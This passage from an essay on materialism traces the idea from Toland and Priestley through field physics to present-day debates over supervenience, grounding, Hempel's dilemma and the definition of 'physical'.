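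An obvious objection to the first step is that anyone can picture a stone lying still. Toland would reply that the stone in the picture has a colour, and that things have colours only because light and the parts of their surfaces move. He said the same of heat and taste. Even divisibility involves motion, because dividing a thing means moving its parts away from each other. Without any action, the stone would lose all the qualities by which we could perceive it. Duncan compares picturing the still stone to drawing an ant as large as a man. The drawing is easy to make, but it is poor evidence that such an ant could exist, because an ant that size would collapse under its own weight.

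This is a reasonable defence, but it only connects matter with motion, and Toland wanted more. He distinguished movement between places from an inner energy underlying it, which he called "autokinesy", a word he probably took from Cudworth. Duncan finds it unclear what this energy is. The examples of colour and heat do not show that it exists, since ordinary movement would explain them equally well.

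If Toland was right, the Activity Argument fails, because it assumes that matter is passive. But a thing can be active without thinking, and Toland himself criticised philosophers who believed that all matter is alive. In an earlier exchange with the French philosopher Pierre Bayle, he suggested that whether a body thinks depends on how its parts fit together. Bayle answered that rearranging the parts of a body can change how they move, but cannot produce thought unless the parts could already think. Leibniz sided with Bayle. Toland's theory of matter does not help much here, because it does not explain how activity in the parts becomes thought in the whole.

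Leibniz thought Toland was a materialist like Hobbes. Duncan finds this plausible, at least about the natural world, but notes that Toland never states the view in the *Letters* or in what survives of these debates.

### Priestley's matter without solidity

Joseph Priestley is now best known as a chemist who isolated oxygen, but he considered theology his real calling, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Priestley*. In an edition of Hartley's work, he remarked with some hesitation that perception probably results from the structure of the brain. People accused him of favouring atheism, and the outcry made him think harder about the subject. He decided that he had been right and published his reasons in *Disquisitions Relating to Matter and Spirit* (1777). The second edition has Bonnet's remark about thinking matter on its title page.

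Priestley started from two of Newton's rules for science. We should accept no more causes than we need to explain what we observe, and we should assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible. He then asked what evidence there was that matter is solid.

Priestley argued that under ordinary pressure a hand never touches the table it rests on, and that the resistance that convinces people the table is solid comes from a force of repulsion. He had experimented with piles of coins and found that it took a considerable weight to press them into even apparent contact. Cold makes the hardest bodies shrink, so there must have been gaps between their parts. Newton had shown that light turns back slightly before it reaches a reflecting surface. Light also passes straight through a diamond, and Priestley could find no sign that any of it struck something solid on the way. In his view,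 wherever anyone had identified the cause of resistance, it was repulsion. He concluded that repulsion causes all resistance, using Newton's second rule, which assigns the same causes to the same effects as far as possible.

Before Priestley, some Newtonians said that all the solid matter in the solar system might fit into a nutshell. Priestley was surprised that they had not gone on to ask whether they needed solid matter at all.

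Priestley argued that attraction is essential to matter. A solid atom must have a shape, and it can keep that shape only if its parts attract one another. Without attraction, the atom would break into smaller pieces, and those into smaller ones, until nothing was left. He concluded that God could not have added attraction to matter that already existed without it, though he allowed that the power might come from God.

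He took this theory from Roger Boscovich and John Michell, who had arrived at it independently. Boscovich, a Jesuit mathematician, held that matter consists of points with no size. Two points attract or repel each other depending on how far apart they are, and when they are extremely close the repulsion grows without limit, so they never meet. Michell, an English clergyman, had been reading a defence of the immaterial soul by Andrew Baxter, who believed that God's power holds the particles of matter together. Michell thought of the particles as bricks and the power as immaterial mortar. But each brick would have to consist of smaller bricks and more mortar, and everything anyone could observe seemed to be an effect of the mortar, so he dropped the particles and kept only the power.

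From this theory of matter Priestley drew a conclusion about the soul:

1. Philosophers believed that matter cannot think because they believed that it is solid and inert.
2. We have no evidence that matter is solid or inert. As far as we know, it is extended and has powers of attraction and repulsion.
3. Nobody has shown that a thing with these powers cannot also have the powers of sensation and thought.
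4. So the nature of matter gives us no reason to believe in a separate soul.

Priestley's argument removes an obstacle to materialism but, as Tapper notes, does not show that materialism is true. His main argument for materialism again used Newton's first rule. Thinking stops or is impaired when the brain is disordered, so he held that the brain is a known cause of thought and that we should not add a soul unless the brain leaves something unexplained. He also argued that a soul that shared no property with the body could not act on it. If the soul has no relation to space, he wrote, "my mind is no more in my body, than it is in the moon". Priestley said his theory of matter was useful but not essential, because he thought he had proved that the mind results from the organisation of the brain, whatever matter might be.

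Some philosophers argued against materialism on the grounds that matter is solid and inert, but Leibniz's mill raises a different problem. A visitor walking through a thinking machine the size of a mill would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain perception. She would be no closer to an explanation if she found points attracting and repelling one another instead. Priestley replied that nobody can see any connection between solidity and gravity either, yet everyone agrees that solid bodies have weight. This shows that a missing explanation is not a disproof. But the two cases are not quite the same, because we can see that a stone falls, whereas we can't tell by looking at a brain whether it thinks or only affects a soul that does. Boscovich, who developed the theory that matter consists of such points, continued to believe in an immaterial soul.

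Priestley thought that thought belongs to the brain as a whole, not to each point of matter in it. Wolfe (2019), in *From the logic of ideas to active-matter materialism*, describes two of his comparisons: a sphere cut in half does not become two spheres, and a vibrating string makes a sound that no particle of it could make alone. Wolfe also finds something odd in Priestley's claim to be continuing Locke's work. Locke had studied how people get and combine their ideas, but had declined to undertake a "physical consideration of the mind". Hartley had stopped short of saying that the vibrating brain thinks. Both had left the nature of the mind open, whereas Priestley made much of what they had said about ideas part of a materialist theory in which the brain has the ideas.

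Critics complained that matter without solidity is nothing at all. Priestley replied that we know any substance only through its properties, so his opponents' solid matter would also be nothing without its properties. They also objected that, on his view, bodies act where they are not. He answered that everyone who accepted Newton had this difficulty, and that an invisible fluid pushing the planets would not remove it, because something would have to push the fluid's particles, and if that were a finer fluid, it would need a finer one still.

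Priestley even said that he would not mind if people called everything "spirit", provided that they recognised as many differences among spirits as they had among substances. Hobbes would probably not have agreed, because he had a definite idea of matter and said that everything was like that. Priestley was flexible about what matter is like, but he insisted that a human being is made of one kind of thing and that thought depends on how that thing is organised.

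### Fields and quantum physics

Physicists later gave up much more of the mechanist picture. In the nineteenth century, Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell explained electricity and magnetism in terms of fields. A magnetic field has a strength and a direction at every point in a region, even where there is no body. When a magnet moves, the change in its field spreads outward at the speed of light. A nail responds to the field at its own location.

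Maxwell hoped that a mechanical medium, the ether, carried the field. After Albert Einstein published the special theory of relativity in 1905, physicists came to treat the field as needing no medium. In 1915 Einstein gave a comparable account of gravity, in which the sun curves space and time around it and the earth follows the curve. This theory removes the pull across empty space that troubled Newton, but does not replace it with a push.

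Quantum mechanics, which physicists developed in the 1920s, moved physics further from the idea of matter as tiny solid bodies. Experiments have found no size for the electron, and on the standard account it never has an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time. Many physicists now think of it as a disturbance in a field. Priestley was right that a hand on a table does not meet some basic solid stuff, but repulsion only partly explains why the hand doesn't pass through. Another part of the explanation is the exclusion principle, the rule that two electrons cannot be in the same state, which is not a force between them. Tables are still solid in the everyday sense, but physicists explain their solidity by the behaviour of enormous numbers of particles and do not treat it as a property of the particles themselves.

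A materialist who accepts modern physics cannot describe the world in Hobbes's terms. These changes in the idea of matter are not evidence for dualism, however, since a field seems no more likely to have feelings than an atom does. The linguist Noam Chomsky concludes from this history that there has been no definite idea of body since Newton, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen uses the same episodes to argue that materialism is an attitude and not a belief.

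### The word "physicalism"

Two members of the Vienna Circle, Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap, introduced the word "physicalism" into philosophy in 1931 and 1932. They may not have meant quite the same thing by it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People often attribute to them the view that every statement has the same meaning as some physical statement. On this view, "the volunteer is in pain" might mean something about how her body is reacting to the heated plate and how it would react if the plate grew hotter.

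This is a thesis about language, so a member of the Circle could call himself a physicalist and still dismiss the dispute between materialists and dualists as empty metaphysics, much as the doubter in the laboratory does.

The thesis is difficult to defend. People talked about their pains long before they knew anything about nerves, so their words for pain are unlikely to have meant anything about nerves. Translating mental words into descriptions of behaviour does not work well either. A volunteer in pain will say so when asked only if she wants to tell the truth, and "wants" is another mental word that needs translating. Smart's comparison with lightning avoids the problem, because it does not require "lightning" and "electrical discharge" to mean the same thing.

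Most philosophers have since abandoned the Vienna Circle's view of metaphysics and now use "physicalism" for a thesis about the world. Some prefer it to "materialism" because of the history of physics. In the early eighteenth century George Berkeley, who did not believe in matter, described it as "an inert, senseless substance" with extension, shape and motion. Gravity is physical, but not obviously material in that sense. Others, including Smart, kept using the older word for the newer thesis. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that this history is a good reason to change words, partly because "physical" is connected with "physical object", and so with matter, as well as with physics.

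A materialist today can use either word without claiming that the world consists of solid particles. If physicists replace fields with something else, she can accept the change and remain a materialist. But she still has to say what makes something physical. If she answers that it is whatever physics describes, she has to choose between current and future physics, a choice known as Hempel's dilemma.

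## What present-day materialists assert, and how it differs from mechanism

Hempel's dilemma concerns the meaning of "physical". A materialist who escaped it would still have to explain how pains, courts and the French language, which don't appear in physics textbooks, are related to particles and fields.

A rough idea of the physical, as the sort of thing that has mass or charge, is enough to start with. Hobbes thought simply that a pain is a motion in the body. Materialists today hold several views about how the mind relates to the physical, some much weaker than his.

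### Supervenience

The American philosopher David Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, imagines a picture on a grid of a million spots, each light or dark. On a smaller grid, with three rows of three spots and only the middle column dark, the picture is a vertical bar whose left side mirrors its right. Nobody can make it lopsided without changing at least one spot, and anyone who copies the nine spots onto another grid copies the symmetry too.

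Changing a spot does not always change the symmetry. If someone darkens the two outer spots in the middle row, the bar becomes a cross, which still has matching sides. Of the 512 ways to fill the grid, 64 have this kind of symmetry.

Philosophers say that the symmetry supervenes on the spots, because two pictures cannot differ in symmetry without differing in their spots. Many materialists think that minds, courts and everything else supervene on the physical in the same way. The usual formula mentions possible worlds, which are complete ways that everything could have been:

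Materialism is true of a world if and only if every physical duplicate of that world is a duplicate of it in every respect.

Suppose another world has the same particles and fields as ours in the same places throughout its history. In that world, a woman physically just like the volunteer in the pain laboratory sits with a heated plate on her arm and presses 7. If materialism is true of our world, her arm hurts exactly as much as the volunteer's. The laboratory's dualist thinks the laws linking pains to brain processes could have been different, so the woman might press 7 and feel nothing. Philosophers call a physical duplicate who feels nothing a zombie.

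Dualists can accept that physical duplicates feel the same in every world that has our laws, including the laws about pain. Howell (2009), in *Emergentism and supervenience physicalism*, calls this weaker kind of supervenience nomological. Only metaphysical supervenience, which covers all possible worlds, whatever their laws, separates materialists from dualists. Researchers can only run experiments in a world with our laws, which helps to explain why their results do not settle the dispute.

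The formula needs some revision. A world could be a physical duplicate of ours but also contain a ghost that never affects anything, so it would not be a duplicate in every respect. By the formula, materialism would then be false of our world merely because such a world is possible. Most materialists want to say that ghosts are possible but don't exist.

Lewis sets aside worlds that contain fundamental properties alien to ours. Frank Jackson considers only minimal physical duplicates, which contain nothing beyond what they need to match our world physically. John Hawthorne found a problem with both repairs. Suppose a certain brain process guarantees pain only when there is no "blocker", a non-physical thing that would cut the connection. Our world has no blockers, and Lewis and Jackson ignore the worlds that have them. They would therefore count our world as a materialist one, even though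 a brain process that a blocker could separate from pain seems too loosely connected to it for materialism.

On Howell's own version of materialism, every physical duplicate of our world either duplicates it in every respect or contains a part that does. This allows a duplicate with an extra ghost, because that is our world with something added. It excludes a duplicate in which a nonphysical "blocker" prevents pain, because that world lacks something ours contains. Howell admits that his version also allows physical duplicates in which rocks have thoughts. He replies that such worlds are weird and ours is not, which seems fair, since materialism is a claim about what our world is like.

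### A dualist who passes the test

Suppose the laboratory's dualist comes to believe that his laws hold in every possible world. He still thinks that pain and the brain process are different things. But he now agrees that every physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate in every respect, so by the formula he is now a materialist.

His new position is necessitation dualism, the view that the physical necessitates the mental although the two are distinct. If this view is coherent, supervenience is too weak to define materialism. The philosopher Kit Fine illustrated the same weakness with an example from outside the philosophy of mind. Wherever Socrates exists, so does the set whose only member is Socrates. The set supervenes on the man, but a set is a very different kind of thing from a man.

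The example also shows that supervenience can run in both directions, since Socrates exists wherever the set does. Materialists want a relation that runs only from the physical to the mental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* similarly argues that if facts about tables reduce to facts about points of spacetime, the reverse should not also hold, and that the logic of supervenience does not guarantee this.

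A materialist might reply that necessitation dualism is incoherent. According to a principle that philosophers trace to David Hume, there are no necessary connections between distinct things. If that is right, the dualist cannot say both that pain is distinct from the brain process and that pain necessarily accompanies it. But Hume's principle is controversial. The set containing only Socrates seems to be a counterexample, since it is distinct from Socrates but necessarily exists if he does.

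Howell defends supervenience in another way. He considers emergentists, who believe that new, non-physical mental properties appear when matter becomes complex enough. An emergentist could claim that the laws of emergence are necessary because physical properties by their nature produce minds. Howell answers that these properties would then contain the seeds of mentality, which brings the view close to panpsychism. He thinks an emergentist who denies this must admit that the laws are not necessary.

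Watson (2013) defends the kind of position Howell wants to exclude, in which conscious phenomena supervene on the physical but have a nature over and above it. Polger, in *Physicalism and Moorean Supervenience*, argues that even irreducible supervenience is not in itself incompatible with physicalism. Still, the example of the dualist who changed his mind gives a good reason to want something stronger than supervenience. He and the materialist agree that the pain could not have been missing but disagree about why, and supervenience alone does not specify the reason. Most philosophers who discuss the problem keep supervenience as a minimum requirement and look for a relation that would explain it.

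### Identity, realisation and grounding

The oldest candidate is identity:

> Every property that anything in the world has is identical with a physical property.

According to the identity theory, being in pain might just be having neurons that fire in a certain pattern. Pautz (2020), in *How to Achieve the Physicalist Dream*, explains the theory's appeal. As a pain gets worse, neurons in certain parts of the brain fire faster. A dualist needs a law to connect the two changes, but for the identity theorist there is only one change, so no law is needed. The theory is also hard to believe in places. When someone wakes from a dreamless sleep and sees a coloured room, the identity theorist has to say that nothing fundamentally new has happened except a change in the pattern of neural firing.

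The main difficulty for the identity theory is that physically different creatures seem able to share mental states, a possibility philosophers call multiple realisability. An octopus, for example, has a nervous system very unlike ours. If pain is a particular pattern in human neurons, no octopus has ever been in pain, and it seems wrong to conclude that without studying octopuses.

The identity theorist can reply that pain is a more complicated physical property. A bar and a cross are both symmetrical, and being symmetrical is just having one of the 64 suitable arrangements. Pain might similarly be the property of having one of many possible neural patterns, or of having some pattern that does a certain job. Pautz thinks such replies can deal with multiple realisability, but he is still inclined to reject the identity theory because the red that people see in a tomato seems to him too simple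 to be any complicated physical property.

A more modest identity theory requires only that each particular thing and event is physical. This is too weak, because it leaves out properties and so a property dualist can accept it. It may also be too strong, because it seems to exclude things whose existence is hardly evidence against materialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. No physical object seems to be that court, since it could move to another building and replace all its judges.

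Materialists who take multiple realisability seriously often turn to realisation:

> Every property is either physical or one that a physical property realises.

On one account of what this means, which Andrew Melnyk has developed in most detail, being in pain is having some property or other that plays a certain causal role. The role might be to be caused by injuries and to make a creature try to get away. One neural property plays the role in the volunteer and another plays it in the octopus, so both are in pain.

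This account has trouble with the properties that define the causal role, such as being injured and trying to get away, because a materialist has to explain those in physical terms too. If they are identical with physical properties, the octopus is a problem again, because its injuries and movements are physically unlike ours. If something physical realises them, they have causal roles of their own, which involve further properties, and the regress has no obvious end.

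Jessica Wilson and Sydney Shoemaker instead hold that a physical property realises a mental one if the mental property's causal powers are among the physical property's powers. The volunteer's neural property can make her press 7 and alter the signal in the scanner, while her pain might have only the power to make her press 7. But a property may be more than a set of powers. If it is, a pain could share all its powers with something physical and still have a different nature, which a property dualist might accept.

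Other materialists appeal to grounding, the relation that philosophers have in mind when they say that one thing is so in virtue of another:

> Every property is either physical or one that a physical property grounds.

Grounding has a direction, which supervenience lacks. A piece of cheese contains a hole because it is perforated, and the set that contains Socrates exists because Socrates does, but he does not exist because of the set. *Comment on Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap* (Blog of the APA, 2018) adds that nothing grounds itself and that grounds are meant to explain what they ground. A materialist who appeals to grounding can therefore admit that the pain and the brain process are distinct, while insisting that the volunteer is in pain because of what her brain is doing.

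Pautz doubts that materialism based on grounding is much of an improvement on dualism. Physicists would like the fundamental laws to be short. A dualist has to add laws that connect brain states with experiences, and these are probably long and messy, because experiences vary greatly and brain states have no simple description in the language of basic physics. A materialist who relies on grounding thinks her principles hold in every possible world, but they have to connect the same brain states with the same experiences, so they are no shorter than the dualist's laws.

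This seems right as a point about simplicity, though she can reply that a grounded pain, unlike pain as the dualist sees it, is not one of the basic ingredients of the world. Jonathan Schaffer, a prominent defender of grounding, doesn't mind readers calling his position dualism, as long as they recognise that he doesn't take the mental to be fundamental. He also denies that consciousness is a special case. Aleksiev, in *Lightweight and Heavyweight Anti-Physicalism*, describes Schaffer's theory as a form of physicalism according to which there are explanatory gaps everywhere.

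### Reduction and the existence of consciousness

Philosophers have used "reduction" in several senses, and whether materialists must be reductionists depends on which one is meant.

A materialist can reject reductionism in several senses. Almost no materialist since Smart has tried to translate talk about pain into talk about neurons. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel held that one theory reduces to another if scientists can derive it from the other using laws that link the two vocabularies. Psychology would reduce to neuroscience in this sense only if each mental term matched a neural one, which multiple realisability makes unlikely. A materialist can also deny that mental properties are identical to physical ones, as defenders of realisation and grounding usually do. She can also deny that someone who knew all the physical facts could work out the mental ones by reasoning alone.

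A non-reductive materialist rejects reduction in one or more of these senses, most often the identity of properties, but still thinks that the physical facts settle the mental ones. Lewis objected to the label. He thought that the picture reduces to its spots simply because it supervenes on them, and that minds reduce to the physical for the same reason. He complained that some philosophers define "reductionism" so that it never applies to their own views.

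Lewis's version of reduction does not require that anyone can carry it out. By his count, a picture with a million spots has 2 to the power of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> supervenient properties, and nearly all are too complicated for anyone to name. Since people can recognise pain, he inferred that it must have some simplicity that most such properties lack. He also thought the vagueness of mental words was no objection, since no one concludes that boiling is more than physical just because it is unclear exactly when simmering becomes boiling.

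Non-reductive materialists face a more serious worry about causation. If a brain process is enough to make the volunteer pull her arm away, it is hard to see what her pain contributes, unless the pain is that process. The American philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued in the 1990s that non-reductive materialism fails for a similar reason. *Nonreductive physicalism or emergent dualism* defends the basic argument but says it depends on a view about causal powers that Kim did not acknowledge. A materialist who does not share that view has more ways to reply.

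Materialists can be reductionists without denying that people are conscious. Lewis called himself "a realist and a reductive materialist about mind". He said that the picture on the grid really exists, although it is nothing over and above the spots, and he thought the same of experiences. Stoljar's *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* traces the question of whether materialism and experience are compatible through Lewis's work, beginning with his first published paper in 1966.

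Some materialists, called illusionists, hold that experiences seem to have special felt qualities but do not really have them. They agree that the volunteer flinches, complains and sincerely reports a 7, and they want to explain why she also believes there is an inner painfulness that no account of her brain could capture. Many other materialists find this view as implausible as dualists do. On Smart's comparison, finding out what pains are would not abolish them, just as finding out what lightning is did not abolish the flashes.

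### What the thesis rules out and leaves open

If materialism is true, there are no souls, and a person's physical duplicate could not lack any of that person's experiences. No basic law of nature adds feelings to an already complete brain, and no mental force moves neurons independently of the physical facts. Whether materialism also excludes panpsychism depends partly on what "physical" means.

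Materialism leaves open which brain processes are painful and whether octopuses have any of them. It does not require the future to follow inevitably from the past, since the laws of physics may involve chance. Nor does it imply that neuroscience will replace psychology. A materialist can also believe that ghosts are possible, as long as she thinks none exist.

Numbers are a harder case for materialists because they do not seem to be anywhere in space or time. If they exist in every possible world, they exist in every physical duplicate of ours, so they pass the supervenience test even if they do not depend on anything physical. This is another sign that the test is too easy to pass. But numbers are a problem for every version of materialism, and philosophers interested mainly in mental states such as pain usually set them aside.

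### Hobbes and the materialists of today

Hobbes would have agreed that there are no immaterial souls, but he understood the alternative differently. Machamer notes in *The Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes* that for Hobbes only bodies can be causes.

Hobbes also thought he could prove materialism from definitions, whereas Lewis considered it a provisional conclusion from the success of physics. Lewis left it to physicists to list the world's fundamental properties, and thought it reasonable to expect that all of them would be physical. He thought a world with nonphysical fundamental properties was possible, so he considered dualists mistaken about our world but not self-contradictory.

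| | Hobbes | Materialists today |
|---|---|---|
| What matter is | Bodies, which fill space and stay as they are until another body pushes them | Whatever is physical, which at present includes fields as well as particles |
| What an explanation must look like | An account of how bodies in contact move one another | No single pattern, as long as the physical facts settle all the others |
| How mind is related to body | Sensations and thoughts are motions in the body | Identity, realisation or grounding, usually with supervenience as a minimum |
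| Which rival they deny | Incorporeal substances, as a contradiction | Souls and also non-physical properties of brains, usually as false but possible |
| What settles what exists | Definitions, and what people can imagine | Mainly physics |

Boeker (2024), in *Materialism from Hobbes to Locke, by Stewart Duncan*, remarks that people who hear "materialism" now often think of the narrower question of whether the human mind is entirely material. Wolfe connects this focus with the identity theorists of the 1960s. Before them, materialism was more often a general claim about reality. The present-day thesis is still about everything, but its defenders discuss mental states such as pain much more than the idea of a corporeal God, which Duncan finds in Hobbes's later work.

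Lewis thought the name "materialism" was worth keeping. Changing it because physicists had discovered fields would "disown our intellectual ancestors", and he compared this to British Rail's decision to rename second-class passengers "standard class customers". Wolfe is more cautious about this ancestry. He calls materialism a discontinuous tradition that philosophers have repeatedly rebuilt on the science of their time: medicine and natural history in the eighteenth century, physics in the early twentieth, and neuroscience since.

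Hobbes and Lewis still agreed that people consist of the same basic ingredients as everything else, that these obey the same laws in a thinking person as in a stone, and that nothing needs to be added to a working body to make it think. They also faced the same difficulty in explaining experience, since it is no more obvious why the firing of some neurons should hurt than why a push in the heart should be heard as a bell.

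The connection is weaker with the eighteenth-century writers who thought that matter itself is alive or sensitive. Even if Maupertuis's theory that molecules have desires was materialism in his day, it may not be now, because many materialists would not call a particle physical if its desires did not come from anything simpler.

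## What counts as physical

Whether a particle with basic desires could be physical depends on what "physical" means. The natural answer is that mass and charge are physical because they appear in physics, but a materialist who gives this answer has to say whether they mean current or future physics.

### Hempel's dilemma

The philosopher Carl Hempel raised this problem for the Vienna Circle's hope that the language of physics could serve for the whole of science. In 1980 he pointed out that eighteenth-century physicists had written about "caloric fluid", which they used to explain heat and which nobody believes in now. Today's terms will presumably change too. Others raised the same problem for the thesis that everything is physical, and Melnyk (1997), in *How to keep the 'physical' in physicalism*, named it Hempel's dilemma. Stoljar's *Hempel’s Dilemma* sets it out roughly as follows:

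1. If the physical properties are by definition those in current physics, materialism is false.
2. If they are by definition those in a finished physics, we do not know what materialism says.
3. They must be one or the other.
4. So either materialism is false or we do not know what it says.

The reason for the first premise is that current physics is almost certainly incomplete. Physicists do not know what dark matter consists of, for example. Suppose they find that its particles have a basic property unlike mass or charge. That property would not be on today's list or depend on anything on it. Materialism would then be false, even though the discovery had nothing to do with minds.

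To support the second premise, Stoljar imagines that physicists complete their work in 3027 with a theory that contains the properties F, G and H. A materialist today can say that everything depends on F, G and H, but she has no idea what these properties are, so she can hardly have evidence that pain depends on them.

Basic feelings might even count as physical, in which case a dualist who believes in them would turn out to be a materialist. Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel’s dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, adds that materialism is a tautology if a finished physics is defined as one that accounts for everything.

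In *There is No Question of Physicalism* (1990), Tim Crane and D. H. Mellor argued that "physical" has either a narrow sense, which makes materialism clearly false, or a broad sense, which makes it almost empty. Philip Pettit replied by defining physicalism as the view that microscopic physical things make up everything and their laws govern everything. Crane admitted in *Reply to Pettit* (1993) that he and Mellor had "exaggerated". Someone who believes in immaterial minds would reject physicalism as Pettit defines it, so there is at least a question of whether it is true.

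Crane did not think this helped materialists much. He agreed that a person has only physical parts, but thought that people have irreducible mental properties and that the laws connecting these with physical properties are not part of physics. To disagree with him, a materialist has to say what makes a property physical, and saying that it appears in physics raises the dilemma again.

### Trusting current physics

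Some materialists rely on current physics. Smart thought that the physics of ordinary matter was essentially complete. Physicists may find new particles in accelerators or distant galaxies, but a brain consists of familiar atoms at a moderate temperature, and it would be surprising if pain depended on anything more exotic. Lewis had in mind a physics much like today's, with some improvements.

Defining the physical by current physics works well for someone who is a materialist only about minds. She can say that minds depend wholly on properties in current physics, a definite claim that may well be true. But materialism in general is supposed to cover everything, including dark matter, which may have properties that current physics leaves out.

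Melnyk accepts the definition even for the general thesis. He counts a property as physical in the narrow sense if physicists can express it in the vocabulary of more or less current physics. He admits that materialism, so defined, is probably false, but argues that people can accept a hypothesis they don't think probable if they think it more probable than its relevant rivals. Similarly, a detective who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the gardener did it might work on that theory if no other suspect is above 10 percent.

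It is surely more probable that everything depends on some improved physics than that everything depends on today's, so Melnyk has to leave improved physics off the list of relevant rivals. This is reasonable if the contest is with dualism, but it suggests that materialists really believe something that the current and improved versions have in common. Defining the physical by today's theories also means taking sides within physics, and *Why physics alone cannot define the 'physical'* (2001) opens with Lewis's remark that materialists want "to side with physics, but not to take sides within physics".

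Stoljar has an objection that would apply even if current physics were complete. Medieval thinkers such as Jean Buridan explained the flight of a thrown stone by its impetus, a power that the thrower gives it and that air and weight gradually wear down. Stones have no impetus, but if they did, it would be as physical as mass, and a world that ran entirely on impetus could be a materialist one. Yet impetus does not appear in current physics and will not appear in a true, finished physics. So neither definition gives the meaning of "physical", and the third premise of the dilemma is false.

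Stoljar thinks "physical" has to do with a kind of theory, which includes impetus theory, Descartes's mechanics, Newton's physics and quantum mechanics. This defeats the argument as Stoljar states it, but it will not satisfy the doubter in the pain laboratory, who asked what "physical" means and is told that a physical property is one that belongs in a physical sort of theory. Stoljar admits that it is very hard to say what sort that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that physical theories might resemble one another like members of a family, with overlapping concepts and methods but no single feature in common. It is unclear whether a theory that includes feelings could belong to the family.

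Spurrett's *Physicalism as an empirical hypothesis* (2017) argues that a materialist who refuses to bet on current science does not have to accept whatever scientists come up with. He thinks the changes materialists have accepted so far are all consistent with materialism, properly described. If so, a definition should allow for fields and dark matter but still exclude something.

### Rocks and their ingredients

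A materialist could define "physical" by reference to objects instead of theories. A property is then physical if it is the sort of property found in typical physical objects, such as rocks and planets, or in their constituents. Hobbes and a quantum physicist can point to the same rock, although they disagree about what it consists of. The definition also covers undiscovered properties, so any unknown property of the electrons in the rock would be physical too.

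The mention of constituents is essential. Rocks are solid, have a definite shape and can break. If only such everyday properties were physical, modern physics would refute materialism, because fields and quantum states do not have them and do not depend on anything that does. Stoljar makes this point in *Physicalism* (2010), which Baltimore (2013) discusses in *Stoljar’s Twin-Physics World*.

However, the definition can count too much as physical. In a world where every rock and planet was conscious, just as people are, consciousness would be a property of typical physical objects, and so a physical property. Materialism could then be true in that world even if the rocks' consciousness did not derive from anything else.

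The encyclopedia gives two replies. The first is that conscious physical objects are not a problem in themselves, since materialists already believe in some. The rocks would be a problem only if they were mental in their ultimate nature. The second is that all definitions by example have this weakness. If we define red as the colour of things like blood, a person who thinks blood is green seems to be confused about red when he is only mistaken about blood, but we don't conclude from this that "red" is meaningless.

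These replies show that the concept of the physical is no worse than many others, but they leave open whether a materialist must reject panpsychism. Some philosophers would say she need not, such as Galen Strawson, who uses "physical" so broadly that experience itself counts as physical. A materialist who disagrees with him will want to say that rocks are good examples of physical objects only if they are not fundamentally mental. She might then wonder whether she still needs examples like rocks to define the physical, or could just define it as what is not fundamentally mental.

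### Physical as non-mental

In *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, Montero and Papineau (2005) argue for defining the physical as the non-mental, an approach called the *via negativa*, or negative way. On this definition, a materialist does not need to predict what physicists will discover about dark matter, because any property they discover is physical unless it is mental.

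The definition suits the debate about consciousness. As Stoljar notes, if the best-known arguments against materialism work, they show that facts about pain do not follow from any facts that leave out experience. Those arguments do not depend on whether the other facts are physical in some further sense.

Carl Gillett and Gene Witmer argue that Hempel's dilemma comes back when defenders of the negative definition try to show that non-mental events never have irreducibly mental causes. The evidence is supposed to come from physiology, but current physiologists cannot explain every bodily movement, and future physiologists might appeal to minds. Montero and Papineau reply that they rely only on the fact that researchers have looked for irreducibly mental causes of movement and have not found any, so they do not need a complete physiology.

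This reply seems to answer the dilemma, since we know what current physiologists have failed to find. It is less clear how much their failure proves. Montero and Papineau admit that seeing no bats in a cellar is poor evidence that there are none if one has only looked by day. *The Via Negativa* (2010) objects that the inductive argument begs the question in favour of physicalism. But a definition can be clear even if the evidence for the thesis it defines is weak.

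Two cases cause more trouble for the definition itself. The first is a pain that is also a brain state, as in the identity theory. If "physical" means "non-mental", an identity theorist contradicts herself, because she is saying that pain is both mental and non-mental. Her theory may be false, but the definition of a word should not make it so. Montero and Papineau avoid this problem by taking "non-mental" to mean "not *sui generis* mental", that is, not mental in a way that is irreducible to anything else. A pain that is nothing more than the firing of nerve fibres then counts as physical.

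The second case is vital force. Vitalists believed that plants and animals have a force that lifeless things lack. They were wrong, but the idea is not contradictory. The vital force in an oak tree would not be mental, so the negative definition would count it as physical, whereas most people would say it was neither. Philosophers of mind can perhaps accept this, because the force in the oak gives them no reason to believe in irreducible feelings, and gravity once seemed just as strange to mechanists. But the resulting thesis is weaker than many materialists had in mind. According to Crane, in *Dualism, Monism, Physicalism*, physicalism must give physical science a special authority as well as deny dualism, and the negative definition alone does not give it that authority.

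Jessica Wilson combines the negative idea with an appeal to physics. In her view, a physical property must be one that physicists deal with, and it must not be fundamentally mental. The first condition excludes vital force unless physicists take it up. The second, which she calls the "no fundamental mentality" constraint, prevents dualism from counting as materialism if a finished physics includes fundamentally mental properties. She can therefore let almost anything else physicists discover count as physical.

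The ban needs careful wording. Suppose a person's mood depends entirely on a basic feeling. The mood is not basic, but a materialist will not want to call it physical. And if there is no basic level, mental properties might depend on other mental properties without end, and none of them would be fundamental. A better version counts a property as physical only if, however we trace what it depends on, we eventually reach something that non-mental properties alone determine. Tiehen (2016), in *Physicalism Requires Functionalism*, adds that a physical property must be one that no fundamentally mental property could realise. For instance, if an immaterial soul could play the causal role of pain, the property of having something that plays that role would not be physical, even in a creature whose brain plays it.

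The encyclopedia objects that the ban rules out by definition a world whose basic properties are both mental and physical. Such a world is far-fetched, but it does not seem impossible. A defender can reply that if the basic ingredients of the world included feelings, most materialists would think they had been wrong, and hearing that the feelings were also physical would not comfort them much. Still, the encyclopedia is right that this is partly a decision about how to use the word "physical".

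### Defining the physical by structure

Another approach is to look for something that physical theories share however much they change. In 1927 Bertrand Russell suggested that physicists describe the world only in logical and mathematical terms. Philosophers who hold similar views today usually allow terms for causes and laws as well. On such a view, to say that an electron has negative charge ultimately means that it has some property that makes it repel and attract certain other things according to certain equations. A property is physical if this limited vocabulary can express it. Physicists may replace the concept of charge with something else, but they will presumably go on using equations.

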